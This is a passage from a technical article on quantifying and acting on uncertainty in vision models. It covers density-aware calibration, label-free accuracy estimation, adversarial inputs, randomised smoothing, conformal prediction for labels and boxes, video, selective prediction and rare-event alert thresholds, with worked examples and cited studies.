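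This answer works for fog, because engineers can collect foggy pictures and count the errors. It helps less with new classes, where every answer the model gives is wrong and engineers can't collect examples of objects nobody has thought of. The evidence is also mostly about classifiers. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies vision-based aircraft landing, notes that very few such monitors exist for object detection. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that different kinds of unfamiliar image produce heavily overlapping values, so an operator who sees a flag can't tell from the value what caused it, or whether to clean the lens or retrain the model.

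### Adjusting the score to how familiar an object is

Density-aware calibration uses familiarity to adjust the confidence score instead of rejecting the image. *Query2Uncertainty* applies it to a detector that places three-dimensional boxes around objects near a car, using pictures from six cameras. For each candidate object, the detector computes a list of 256 numbers, the query, from which it derives the class and the box. The method then has four steps:

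1. The researchers run the detector on its training data and save the queries of all correct detections.
2. For each class, they fit a model of how densely these queries fill each part of the 256-dimensional space.
3. For a new detection, the system looks up the density at its query. It expresses the result as *d*, the number of standard deviations above or below the average on held-out calibration data.
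4. It adjusts the temperature for that one detection to *T* × [1 + *γ* tanh(*s* × *d*)]. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so *γ* caps the adjustment, and *s* sets its direction and strength.

Suppose *T* = 1.2, *γ* = 0.5 and *s* = −1. A detection with a logit of 2 and average familiarity gets a score of 0.84. If its query's density were instead two standard deviations below average, the temperature would rise to 1.78 and the score would drop to 0.75.

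In the first test, the researchers fitted the corrections on ordinary street scenes and measured the error on scenes with ten kinds of artificial damage at three severities. In the second, they trained the detector and fitted the corrections on scenes from Boston, then measured the error on scenes from Singapore. The table gives the detection calibration error (D-ECE) of the camera-based detector. Isotonic regression did best here, so the density-aware version applies it to a weighted sum of score and density instead of changing a temperature.

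| Correction | Damaged scenes | Built in Boston, tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.101 |
| Isotonic regression per class | 0.074 | 0.051 |
| Density-aware isotonic regression per class | 0.072 | 0.036 |

Using density reduced the error only slightly on damaged scenes. Fitting a separate correction for each class helped far more, since a single isotonic regression for all classes left an error of 0.120. Even the small gain from density required a slower density model, which took 9 milliseconds per batch of 300 queries. A simpler one took 0.6 milliseconds but only reduced the error from 0.0745 to 0.0743. Density helped more with the location-aware error, which fell from 0.243 to 0.222, and in the move to Singapore, where the D-ECE fell by 29%.

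Roschewitz and colleagues tested an earlier density-aware method on their eight image classification tasks. It helped considerably with mammograms from other scanners, worsened some results on tissue slides and changed little on many of the other tasks. A density-aware method is therefore worth trying where there are test data from a second site to check it, but it may not help on every task.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

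An operator who moves a camera to a new site often has thousands of images from it but no labels. The simplest way to estimate the model's accuracy at the new site is to average its confidence on those images. This estimate is right if the confidence scores are calibrated there, but it is usually too high because networks tend to become overconfident when the data differ from their training data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports the same bias for radar.

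Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead. They choose it on labelled images from the old site, so that the share of images scoring below it equals the model's error rate. For example, if the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images and 100 images score below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 250 of 1,000 images from the new site score below 0.62, the estimated accuracy there is 75%. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but the share of images below the threshold must still match the error rate at the new site.

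On newly collected versions of ImageNet photographs, a variant that uses entropy instead of the top score estimated accuracy with an average error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence after temperature scaling. Its errors were much larger when the classes contained subtypes absent from training. On one such collection, covering 26 classes of objects, its estimates were off by 18 points, compared with 30 for average confidence.

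No method can work for every kind of shift, because accuracy depends on the labels and the same images are compatible with different labels. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 clips from the old site someone is lying on the ground, and 50 of these people have fallen while 50 are resting. The system calls all 100 "fallen". At the new site, 300 of 1,000 unlabelled clips show someone lying down. There are two ways to read this:

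- If the link from image to label is unchanged (covariate shift), half of the 300 are resting. The system makes 150 errors and its accuracy is 85%.
- If falls have become more common but each class looks the same as before (label shift), 5.3% of the people who have not fallen are still lying down. The 300 clips then contain about 261 falls and 39 people resting, and the accuracy is 96%.

The images and scores are identical in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate for both and must be wrong in at least one. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, accuracy at the new site can be determined only if assumptions about the shift fix how likely each label is for each image there.

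Newer methods therefore do better within the kinds of shift they assume. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) focuses on changes in how images are taken, such as a different scanner. Its tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class, which also lets it estimate recall and precision. Across 6,572 test settings, MOVAL outperformed earlier methods in several areas, and its estimation error on real-world classification was 43% lower. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that studies usually assume one source of change, although a new population and faulty data can occur together.

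*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) evaluates object detectors by altering each image in several ways and measuring how well the resulting boxes overlap. In controlled tests, the score had over 90% agreement with measures that need labels, including one that combines precision and recall. The method assumes that errors change from one version of an image to the next. A detector that places a box on the same shadow in every version, or misses the same pedestrian in all of them, would look reliable. Even a few hundred labelled images from the new site are a useful check on any of these estimates, because they test the assumption behind it.

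### Inputs chosen by an opponent

Unlike fog, an attacker can choose which pictures a model fails on. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model produce a chosen output. The attacker may change the predicted label, so that the model classifies a person as a dustbin with a confidence of 0.99, or may change only the confidence score. Lowering the score of a correct "person" label from 0.9 to 0.4 is enough to suppress an alert with a threshold of 0.5.

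Calibration doesn't protect against an opponent who chooses the inputs, because it describes how often predictions with a given score were right on past inputs. If 9,900 of 10,000 predictions scored at 0.99 were right, the score was well calibrated. But an opponent who finds one input like the other 100 can use it repeatedly, and the prediction will be wrong every time.

Monitors for unfamiliar inputs have the same weakness. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) describes alterations that change a classifier's decision without changing the number a monitor checks. The paper's monitor combines the energy, how close the image is to a decision boundary, and whether the decision stays the same under simple transformations of the image. It had a better average result than 15 other monitors on four large networks. But the alterations tested were not designed to defeat the combination, so the result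 does not show how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it.

### A defence with a proof

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against any opponent, within a stated limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set it out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label wins with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half, no change to the original image smaller than the radius *R* can alter the result:

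*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The proof compares noisy copies of the original image with noisy copies of the altered one. If the alteration is small compared with the noise, most copies could have come from either image, so the vote cannot change much. At worst, an alteration of size *r* reduces the winning share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This equals one half exactly when *r* = *R*.

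Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, *σ* is 0.25, and the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies of a picture "person". The true *p* could still be below 1, but we can be 99.9% confident that it is at least 0.993. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.46 ≈ 0.62. With 10,000 copies in agreement, the radius would be 0.80.

A radius of 0.62 is small. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of this size spread evenly over them would alter each by only 0.0016, less than half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, which is outside the guarantee, and a sticker on a road sign, a rotated camera or fog is far outside it.

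More noise widens the radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label against changes of up to 0.5 for 49% of test images. The computation is also heavy, since every image needs at least 1,000 passes. The proof covers only the label that wins the vote, not the original network's confidence score, and it does not show that the label is right. If the system mistakes a mannequin for a person in all 1,000 copies, "person" gets the same radius of 0.62.

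## Prediction sets and boxes with a stated error rate

Unlike randomised smoothing, conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the true label. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik introduced it in 1998. Instead of one label, the system returns a prediction set, such as {person, mannequin}, that contains the true label at a rate the user chooses, for example 90%. The method works with any classifier or detector, even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated.

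### The algorithm

The most common version needs a trained model and some labelled images that the model has not trained on. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe these steps:

1. Choose a measure of how badly a label fits an image, here called the misfit. (Papers call it the nonconformity score.) A simple choice is 1 minus the model's confidence score for that label.
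2. Compute the misfit of the true label for each of the *n* held-out images.
3. Sort these misfits and take the *k*th smallest as the cut-off, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up and *α* is the accepted error rate.
4. For a new image, keep every label whose misfit is no larger than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration images and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest misfit. If that is 0.80, the system keeps every label with a confidence score of at least 0.20. A box with scores of 0.67 for "person", 0.24 for "mannequin" and 0.09 for "dog" gets the set {person, mannequin}. With a more accurate model the cut-off might be 0.30, and a box with these scores would get no label.

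With only eight calibration images, *k* would be 9, but there would be no ninth misfit, so the system would have to keep every label. An error rate of 10% therefore needs at least nine calibration images.

### Why the rate holds

The proof assumes that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent random draws from the same source meet this condition.

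If all 100 misfits are sorted from smallest to largest, with no ties, the new case is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. Its true label is in the prediction set exactly when its misfit is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which happens when it is in one of the first 90 places. The probability of that is 90/100.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that the coverage holds even for a model that fits the data extremely poorly, though such a model's prediction sets will be large. If the misfits were random noise, the system would return a random selection of labels, just large enough to contain the true label 90% of the time. The size of the sets therefore matters as much as their coverage.

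### What the 90% refers to

The 90% is an average over both new images and possible calibration samples. An installer calibrates a camera only once, and the sample used may give coverage below 90%. With 99 calibration images, the coverage on future images follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Coverage would be below 85% in about 6% of installations. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration images, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

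The average over new images can also hide a large failure in one condition:

| | Images | Sets that contain the truth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 850 | 94% |
| Night | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The 90% coverage guarantee can hold overall even when the prediction sets for night-time images contain the true label only about half the time. Coverage can also be low for rare classes or images taken in rain. Sets with a single label may be right more or less than 90% of the time, so Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring coverage separately for each set size.

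Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every individual image. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee this without further assumptions. The difficulty is that almost every image occurs only once, so there are no repeated cases in which to count errors.

### Calibrating each condition separately

Running the algorithm separately on day and night images restores 90% coverage in both. If the night-time cut-off is 0.97, the system keeps every label that scores at least 0.03 on a night image. The night-time sets have to grow to reach 90% coverage because the images contain no more information than before.

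Calibrating by class gives each class its own cut-off. The true class of a new image is unknown, so the system compares each candidate label's score with the cut-off for that label's class. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) shows that this guarantees coverage for every class.

Separate guarantees for each group require more labelled data, since each group needs its own calibration cases. Twenty classes under two kinds of light make 40 groups, which need 40,000 cases at 1,000 each. Cases of rare events are even harder to collect. If 20 in 10,000 clips contain a fall, someone would have to search about 500,000 clips to find 1,000 falls, and about 4,500 to find the minimum of nine. Separate guarantees for night and for rain also don't guarantee the error rate on rainy nights.

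A different misfit can reduce the differences in coverage between groups without extra data. The simple misfit gives the smallest sets on average, but its coverage tends to be too low for hard groups and too high for easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets use a misfit that adds up the confidence scores from the most likely label down to the true one. In the example above, if the object is really a mannequin, the misfit is 0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91. This often improves coverage for hard groups, but the guarantee still applies only to the overall average.

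### Margins around a box

When the model predicts a single number, the misfit can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest of 99 distance errors is 2 metres, an estimate of 30 metres becomes a range from 28 to 32 metres.

Each of a box's four sides can be wrong. If each side's margin fails in 10% of cases and the failures never coincide, 40% of the boxes fail. The Bonferroni correction therefore gives each side a quarter of the accepted error rate. For 90% coverage of whole boxes, each side is allowed a 2.5% error rate, and its cut-off is the 98th smallest error among 99 calibration boxes. The correction works however the four errors are related, but the margins are wider than necessary if several sides tend to fail together. Dorise, Bellizzi and colleagues (2026) use it in *TriCCOT*, a detector for satellites, with an error rate of 15% for the whole box. The enlarged box goes to a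 second network, which needs the whole object in the box to classify it.

Another option is to give each box one misfit, the largest distance by which the true object extends past any side. If the object extends 3 pixels past the left side and 8 past the right, the misfit is 8. One cut-off then covers all four sides, but they all get the same margin.

A fixed margin of 10 pixels hardly matters for a nearby lorry but can double the width of the box around a distant pedestrian. Scaled margins avoid this by dividing each side's error by the standard deviation that the network predicts for that side. The network learns to predict this deviation through the Gaussian loss that Kendall and Gal used. If the cut-off for the ratio is 2, a side with a predicted deviation of 1 pixel gets a margin of 2 pixels, and a side with a deviation of 10 pixels gets a margin of 20.

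*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and scaled margins on three collections of driving images. The researchers split the detections at random 100 times, each time using 80% for calibration and 20% for testing. Their main experiment allowed an error rate of 10% per side, which guarantees only 60% coverage for a whole box.

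| Collection | Detections | Objects fully inside the box, fixed margins | Scaled margins | Overlap with the true box, fixed margins | Scaled margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1,589 | 75% | 72% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BDD | 37,189 | 74% | 72% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| CODA | 4,931 | 72% | 70% | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Coverage was well above 60%, probably because errors on different sides often occurred together, but in most of these tests more than a quarter of the objects still stuck out of their enlarged boxes. Scaling made the boxes tighter but lowered coverage by 2 or 3 percentage points. On BDD the boxes were loose with or without scaling, because a box that contains the whole object and overlaps it by 0.43 has more than twice the object's area.

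The detector tested on CODA was trained on BDD, so the test involves distribution shift. But the calibration cases also came from CODA, so the result does not show what happens when a system is calibrated in one setting and used in another.

### Sets for class and location together

A box's margin may depend on its class, which is uncertain. Ries and colleagues therefore first compute a set of labels and then use the widest margin among them. If the set is {car, van} and the margins are 6 and 9 pixels, the box gets a 9-pixel margin.

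They tested this on KITTI with an error rate of 1% for the class and 5% for each side of the box. The label sets contained the true class 99.85% of the time and had 1.77 labels on average. The boxes contained the whole object in 88% of cases with either kind of margin, above the guaranteed 80%. Scaling made more difference here, with an overlap with the true box of 0.70 for scaled margins and 0.59 for fixed ones.

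For class and box together, Ries and colleagues multiply the two coverage rates (0.99 × 0.80) to get 79.2%. This requires that class errors and box errors are independent or tend to occur together. Without that assumption, the error rates can be added (1% + 20% = 21%), which gives a joint coverage of at least 79%.

### Objects without a box

Adding a margin to each predicted box does not cover objects that the detector missed. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians, and its enlarged boxes contain 90% of those it finds. Only 72 of the 100 pedestrians are then inside a box, although the stated coverage is 90%.

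Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, bring missed objects into the calibration. They build on conformal risk control, which replaces the yes-or-no question of coverage with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of an image's objects that are missing. The user picks the least cautious setting for which

(sum of the losses on *n* calibration images + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

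The added 1 is the worst possible loss on the new image. With 2,500 images and an error rate of 2%, the losses can total at most 49.

The method lowers the detector's confidence cut-off until the detector keeps enough boxes. It then pairs each true object with the nearest of these boxes and finds the margin and the label threshold that keep the other two error rates within their limits. Reusing the same images for both steps could bias the second step, so the method calibrates the margin with a slightly stricter confidence cut-off than the one it uses on new images.

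Andéol and colleagues tested it on 5,000 COCO photographs, half for calibration and half for testing. They allowed error rates of 2% for the number of boxes, 5% for location and 5% for class. These are the results for DETR, a widely used detector:

| Loss | Limit | Measured | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the image has fewer boxes than objects | 2% | 1.9% | 26.4 boxes per image |
| Shortfall of boxes as a share of the objects | 2% | 1.8% | 18.9 boxes per image |
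| Share of objects not fully inside their box | 5% | 4.9% | Box sides 1.58 times as long |
| Share of each object's area outside its box | 5% | 5.1% | Box sides 1.06 times as long |
| Share of objects whose label set lacks the true class | 5% | 5.1% | 1.04 labels per box |

The error rates were at or very near their limits. The sizes look better than a user could get in practice, because each row uses the best choice of all the other settings. Pairing objects with boxes by position gave sides 1.06 times as long but 44 labels per box. Pairing by class gave 1.04 labels per box but sides 15 times as long. A mixture of the two gave sides 1.40 times as long and 8.7 labels per box. With looser limits of 3%, 10% and 10%, the mixture gave sides 1.04 times as long and 0.91 labels per box, so some boxes had no label.

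The guarantee about missed objects is also weaker than it appears. The first step checks only the number of boxes, so in a picture of ten pedestrians, ten boxes on one bus would satisfy it. In the second step, several objects can share a box, and a pedestrian with no box of their own counts as covered if a neighbour's enlarged box is big enough to include them. The proof also assumes that the detector produces at least one candidate in every image.

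The guarantee does not cover false alarms. Its proof requires a loss that never rises as the settings become more cautious, but precision can rise or fall as the number of boxes grows. The average COCO image has 7.3 labelled objects, so about 19 of the 26.4 boxes are surplus.

### Why video breaks the proof

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. At 25 frames a second, 99 consecutive frames last about four seconds. If they all show the same man in a dark coat, their 99 misfits are close to one measurement repeated 99 times, and the cut-off may be far too low for the next person. The order of the frames also carries information, since frame 100 resembles frame 99 much more than frame 1.

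Splitting frames at random into calibration and test sets makes the measured coverage look right even if the system would fail on a new clip, because nearly every test frame has a near-twin in the calibration set. It is safer to calibrate on one frame from each of many separate clips. The 90% coverage rate then applies to a randomly chosen frame from a new clip, but the errors may still cluster. For example, the system could be right throughout nine clips and wrong in all 250 frames of a tenth.

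Dependence between frames reduces coverage less when it is short compared with the recording. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) simulated data in which each error shared random disturbances with the previous *t* errors. The loss of coverage was roughly proportional to *t*/*n*, where *n* is the number of calibration points, and they proved a bound of this kind for a wider class of processes. If frames affect each other over two seconds (50 frames) and the recording has 10,000 frames, *t*/*n* is 0.5%. An earlier bound, based on the square root of this ratio, allows a loss of around 7%. Barber and Pananjady did not test video, where a parked van can block the view for hours and a recording may contain only one nightfall.

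### Adjusting the error rate as the video runs

Adaptive conformal inference does not need exchangeability. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate with a working rate *α*ₜ, which the system changes after each prediction:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ)

Here *α* is the target error rate, errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is the step size. With a target of 10% and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

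The working rate cannot drift far. Once it falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so the next prediction is a hit and the rate rises. Once it exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next prediction is a miss and the rate falls. The hits and misses must therefore nearly balance, and after *T* steps

|share of misses − *α*| ≤ [max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*] / (*γT*).

With a starting value of 10%, the right-hand side is 181/*T*, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 frames, which is under seven minutes of video. Most of this allowance covers cases with too few misses. The same argument shows that the number of misses can never exceed a tenth of the frames by more than 21. This holds for any sequence of images, even one an opponent has chosen.

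Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. They chose to show four of twelve stocks because a fixed error rate clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, it failed during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rate, coverage over periods of 500 trading days stayed as close to 90% as it would have if misses were random and independent.

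The long-run guarantee leaves out several things that matter for a camera:

- **Usefulness of the sets.** A program that ignored the video, returned every label nine times out of ten and returned none the tenth time would also reach 90%. *When World Models Lie* (2026) restates the conditions of the proof, which include letting the sets become infinite and not forcing the working rate to stay between 0 and 1.
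- **Coverage at a given moment.** After a sudden change, the method can miss 23 frames in a row before the working rate drops below 0 and the set includes everything. A larger step shortens this delay but makes the set sizes swing more. All the misses could also fall at night. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods. It drops three assumptions behind an earlier bound of this kind, including that the size of the shift is known.
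- **The true answer.** The update needs to know after every step whether the set contained the truth, and a camera that nobody watches never receives the true label. A system that forecasts where a pedestrian will be in one second can check its forecast against a later frame, but only if the detector finds the pedestrian again.

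## Deciding when to answer, abstain or raise an alert

A prediction set that lists every label keeps its guarantee but gives a guard nothing to act on. The system could instead abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate, which is the fraction of inputs that get an answer, and should also lower the error rate among the answers given. Here is an invented example with 1,000 clips:

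| Threshold | Clips answered | Wrong answers | Answer rate | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 32 | 80% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1% |

Plotting the last column against the answer rate, usually called "coverage" in this field, gives the risk-coverage curve. If the scores were unrelated to errors, the curve would stay flat at 10%.

### Chow's rule

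The best threshold depends on what errors and abstentions cost. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, traces the idea back to Chow, who wrote about character recognition in 1957. Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost *d*. If the answer is right with probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Abstaining is cheaper when *d* < 1 − *p*, so the system should abstain when

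*p* < 1 − *d*.

For example, if a wrong parking fine costs a car park operator £50 to correct and a manual check of the plate costs £1, *d* is 0.02. The system should then answer only when it is at least 98% likely to be right. With two possible labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a check is never worth making if it costs more than half as much as an error.

The rule works only if the score equals the probability that the answer is right. If answers scored 0.98 are right only 90% of the time, each one costs £5 on average, and the operator would have saved money by paying for the check.

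### Ranking is not calibration

Once the answer rate is fixed, only the order of the scores decides which cases get an answer. A calibrated model can order its cases badly, and a miscalibrated one can order them perfectly. These two models each label 100 pictures and get 80 right:

| | Score when right | Score when wrong | ECE | What a threshold can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | Answer all 100 or none |
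| Model B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.18 | At 0.97, answer exactly the 80 it gets right |

Recalibration could fix model B's scores, but no adjustment of model A's scores could separate its wrong answers from its right ones. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), a paper on answering questions about video with sound, distinguishes calibration on average, which model A has, from a stronger kind. In the stronger kind, each score equals the chance that the model's answer to that particular input is right. Only this kind makes the top softmax score the best possible guide to when to abstain.

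*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that answers every case it would get right before any it would get wrong. With 90% accuracy, such a system could answer 90% of inputs without error. The model in the first table has a 4% error rate when it answers 80% of inputs, so it falls 4 percentage points short of the ideal. Some of this shortfall may be unavoidable. If a plate is too blurred to tell an 8 from a 9, no score can separate the right guesses from the wrong ones. The rest can come from a weak model, poor ranking, a small test sample or distribution shift.

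Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly improved this ranking, because it rarely changes the order of the scores. Methods that combined several models or used more of the network's internal features did better.

With three or more classes, the order can also depend on how the system turns its class probabilities into one score. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives an example of two images, one with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and the other with 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. The first image ranks higher by top probability, but the second ranks higher by the gap between the top two probabilities (0.32 against 0.21). A temperature of 0.5 would also reverse the order by top probability, since it changes the top probabilities to 0.70 for the first image and 0.75 for the second. The predicted labels stay the same in each case.

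### Measures that mislead

Researchers often compare confidence scores by their AUROC, the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't measure how many errors the model makes, which matters when a method also changes the classifier. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that a method called ConfidNet had a better AUROC than dropout on two collections of small photographs. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and it performed better than ConfidNet when the evaluation also included accuracy.

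Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error among answered cases over all answer rates. Two years later, members of the same group showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) that a few confident errors can dominate this average. If only the highest-scoring answer is wrong, the error rate is 100% after one answer, 50% after two and 33% after three, and all of these enter the average. With 10,000 predictions, moving a single error from 100th place to first more than doubles its contribution, though hardly any user would run a system that answers fewer than 100 inputs in 10,000.

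In one comparison, the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking got the better AURC. The other method had made a few very confident mistakes, mostly on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of wrong answers by all inputs instead of by the answered ones, and then averaging over all answer rates. The result is

(1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)².

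With an accuracy of 0.9 and an AUROC of 0.9, the new measure is 0.009 + 0.005 = 0.014, so on average 1.4% of all inputs get a wrong answer that passes the threshold. Moving the error from 100th place to first now raises its contribution by only 1%. The new measure changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six image collections.

### Plain softmax scores are hard to beat

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research fields on tasks that included wildlife photographs and tissue slides. None of the published alternatives beat the top softmax score across realistic kinds of failure, whether that score came from one pass or was averaged over dropout passes. Methods built to detect unfamiliar images did best only on new classes, and mainly on those very different from the training data, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

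Rounding had put softmax scores at a disadvantage in some earlier comparisons. At the usual 32-bit precision, one accurate network's scores rounded to exactly 1 for 82% of test images, which made it impossible to rank those images by confidence. Using 64-bit precision raised the network's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95.

Results had changed only slightly by October 2026, when Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 19 existing scores and a new one of their own on 385 combinations of five networks and 77 kinds of shifted images. The closest existing rival to their score, which adds a measure of unusual features to the softmax score, had an AUROC at least as high as plain softmax in only 215 combinations, and 0.039 lower in the worst case. Some scores based on distance in feature space did worse than chance on one network.

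Shin and Kim explain that such distances mostly measure how clearly a picture belongs to one class, which the softmax score already reflects. Their method removes the directions in which the features vary most, measures how far the remainder lies from that of training pictures in the predicted class, and combines this distance with the softmax score. It matched or beat plain softmax in 379 combinations and was never more than 0.0002 worse. But the gains were small. The average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on the network with the best softmax ranking, and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on the one with the worst. The method also misses a picture that looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

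Adding a poor signal can make results worse. In Gogulapati's smaller test, on photographs in ten classes, softmax score and entropy together had an AUROC of 0.924, and adding a simple feature distance lowered it to 0.881. The test used one network and one training run, with no shifted images, so it is weak evidence about distance measures in general. It is sensible to start with the softmax score at full precision and add another signal only if it catches more errors on images from the intended site. These comparisons all concern labels for whole images, and the ranking of methods may differ for boxes or video.

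### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

An operator who can't quantify the harm from errors can set a limit instead, such as at most 5% of answers wrong. Gogulapati runs the model on labelled images it has not trained on and counts the errors among the answered images at each candidate threshold. A standard formula converts each count into an upper bound on the true error rate. The system then uses the threshold at which it answers the most images while this bound stays below 5%.

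Small samples make the bound on the error rate loose. A single threshold fixed in advance needs at least 59 answered images, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Gogulapati considered 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and trying many combinations raises the risk that one passes by luck. After correcting for this, even a threshold with no errors needs 171 answered images.

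With 1,000 labelled images, a threshold on the entropy score allowed the system to answer 85% of new images within the 5% limit, and 2% of those answers were wrong. With 250 labelled images, no threshold qualified for either the feature distance or the combination that included it. As with prediction sets, the guarantee no longer holds if fog settles in front of the camera.

### Alerts for rare events

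An alert system answers a yes-or-no question in which "yes" is rare. The fall alarm described earlier was right in 15% of its alerts, with a fall in one clip in 500. Guns are much rarer. Suppose one clip in 100,000 shows a gun, and a detector catches 99% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alert is real:

P(gun | alert) = recall × base rate / [recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

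= 0.99 × 0.00001 / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098.

In ten million clips, the detector finds 99 of 100 guns and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so about 1% of its alerts are correct. Finding the last gun would add one true alert and leave that share at about 1%. To make half the alerts correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, from one clip in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

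This arithmetic also applies to high confidence scores. If engineers calibrated the detector on test clips of which half showed a gun, a score of 0.90 meant odds of 9 to 1 that a clip showed one. In use, where 1 clip in 100,000 shows a gun, the same score means odds of 9 to 99,999, or a probability of about 1 in 11,000.

Whether to raise an alert at such a low probability again depends on costs. If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed gun costs *M*, staying silent has an expected cost of *pM* and an alert has one of (1 − *p*)*F*. The alert is worth raising when

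*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a gun is 1,000 times as bad as asking a guard to look at a picture, the threshold for asking the guard is a 0.1% chance that the gun is real. An alert with a 1% chance is well above that. Sending armed police does far more harm when the alarm is false, so that step needs a much higher probability.

### Why repeated frames help less than expected

A common way to cut false alarms is to require a detection in several frames before raising an alert. If the gun detector's figures are treated as rates per frame and its errors were independent, requiring detections in three consecutive frames would lower the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion. Recall would drop only to 97%, and more than 99.9% of alerts would be real.

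But an umbrella that looks like a gun in one frame usually looks like one in the next. Suppose 80% of false alarms come from such objects and persist through all three frames, while the other 20% come from passing noise. The rule removes almost all the false alarms caused by noise, but the overall false-alarm rate falls only to 0.08%, and the share of alerts that are real rises only from 1% to 1.2%. A view from another angle, or a frame taken after the person has turned, helps more than another frame from the same moment.

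### Number plates in Roseville

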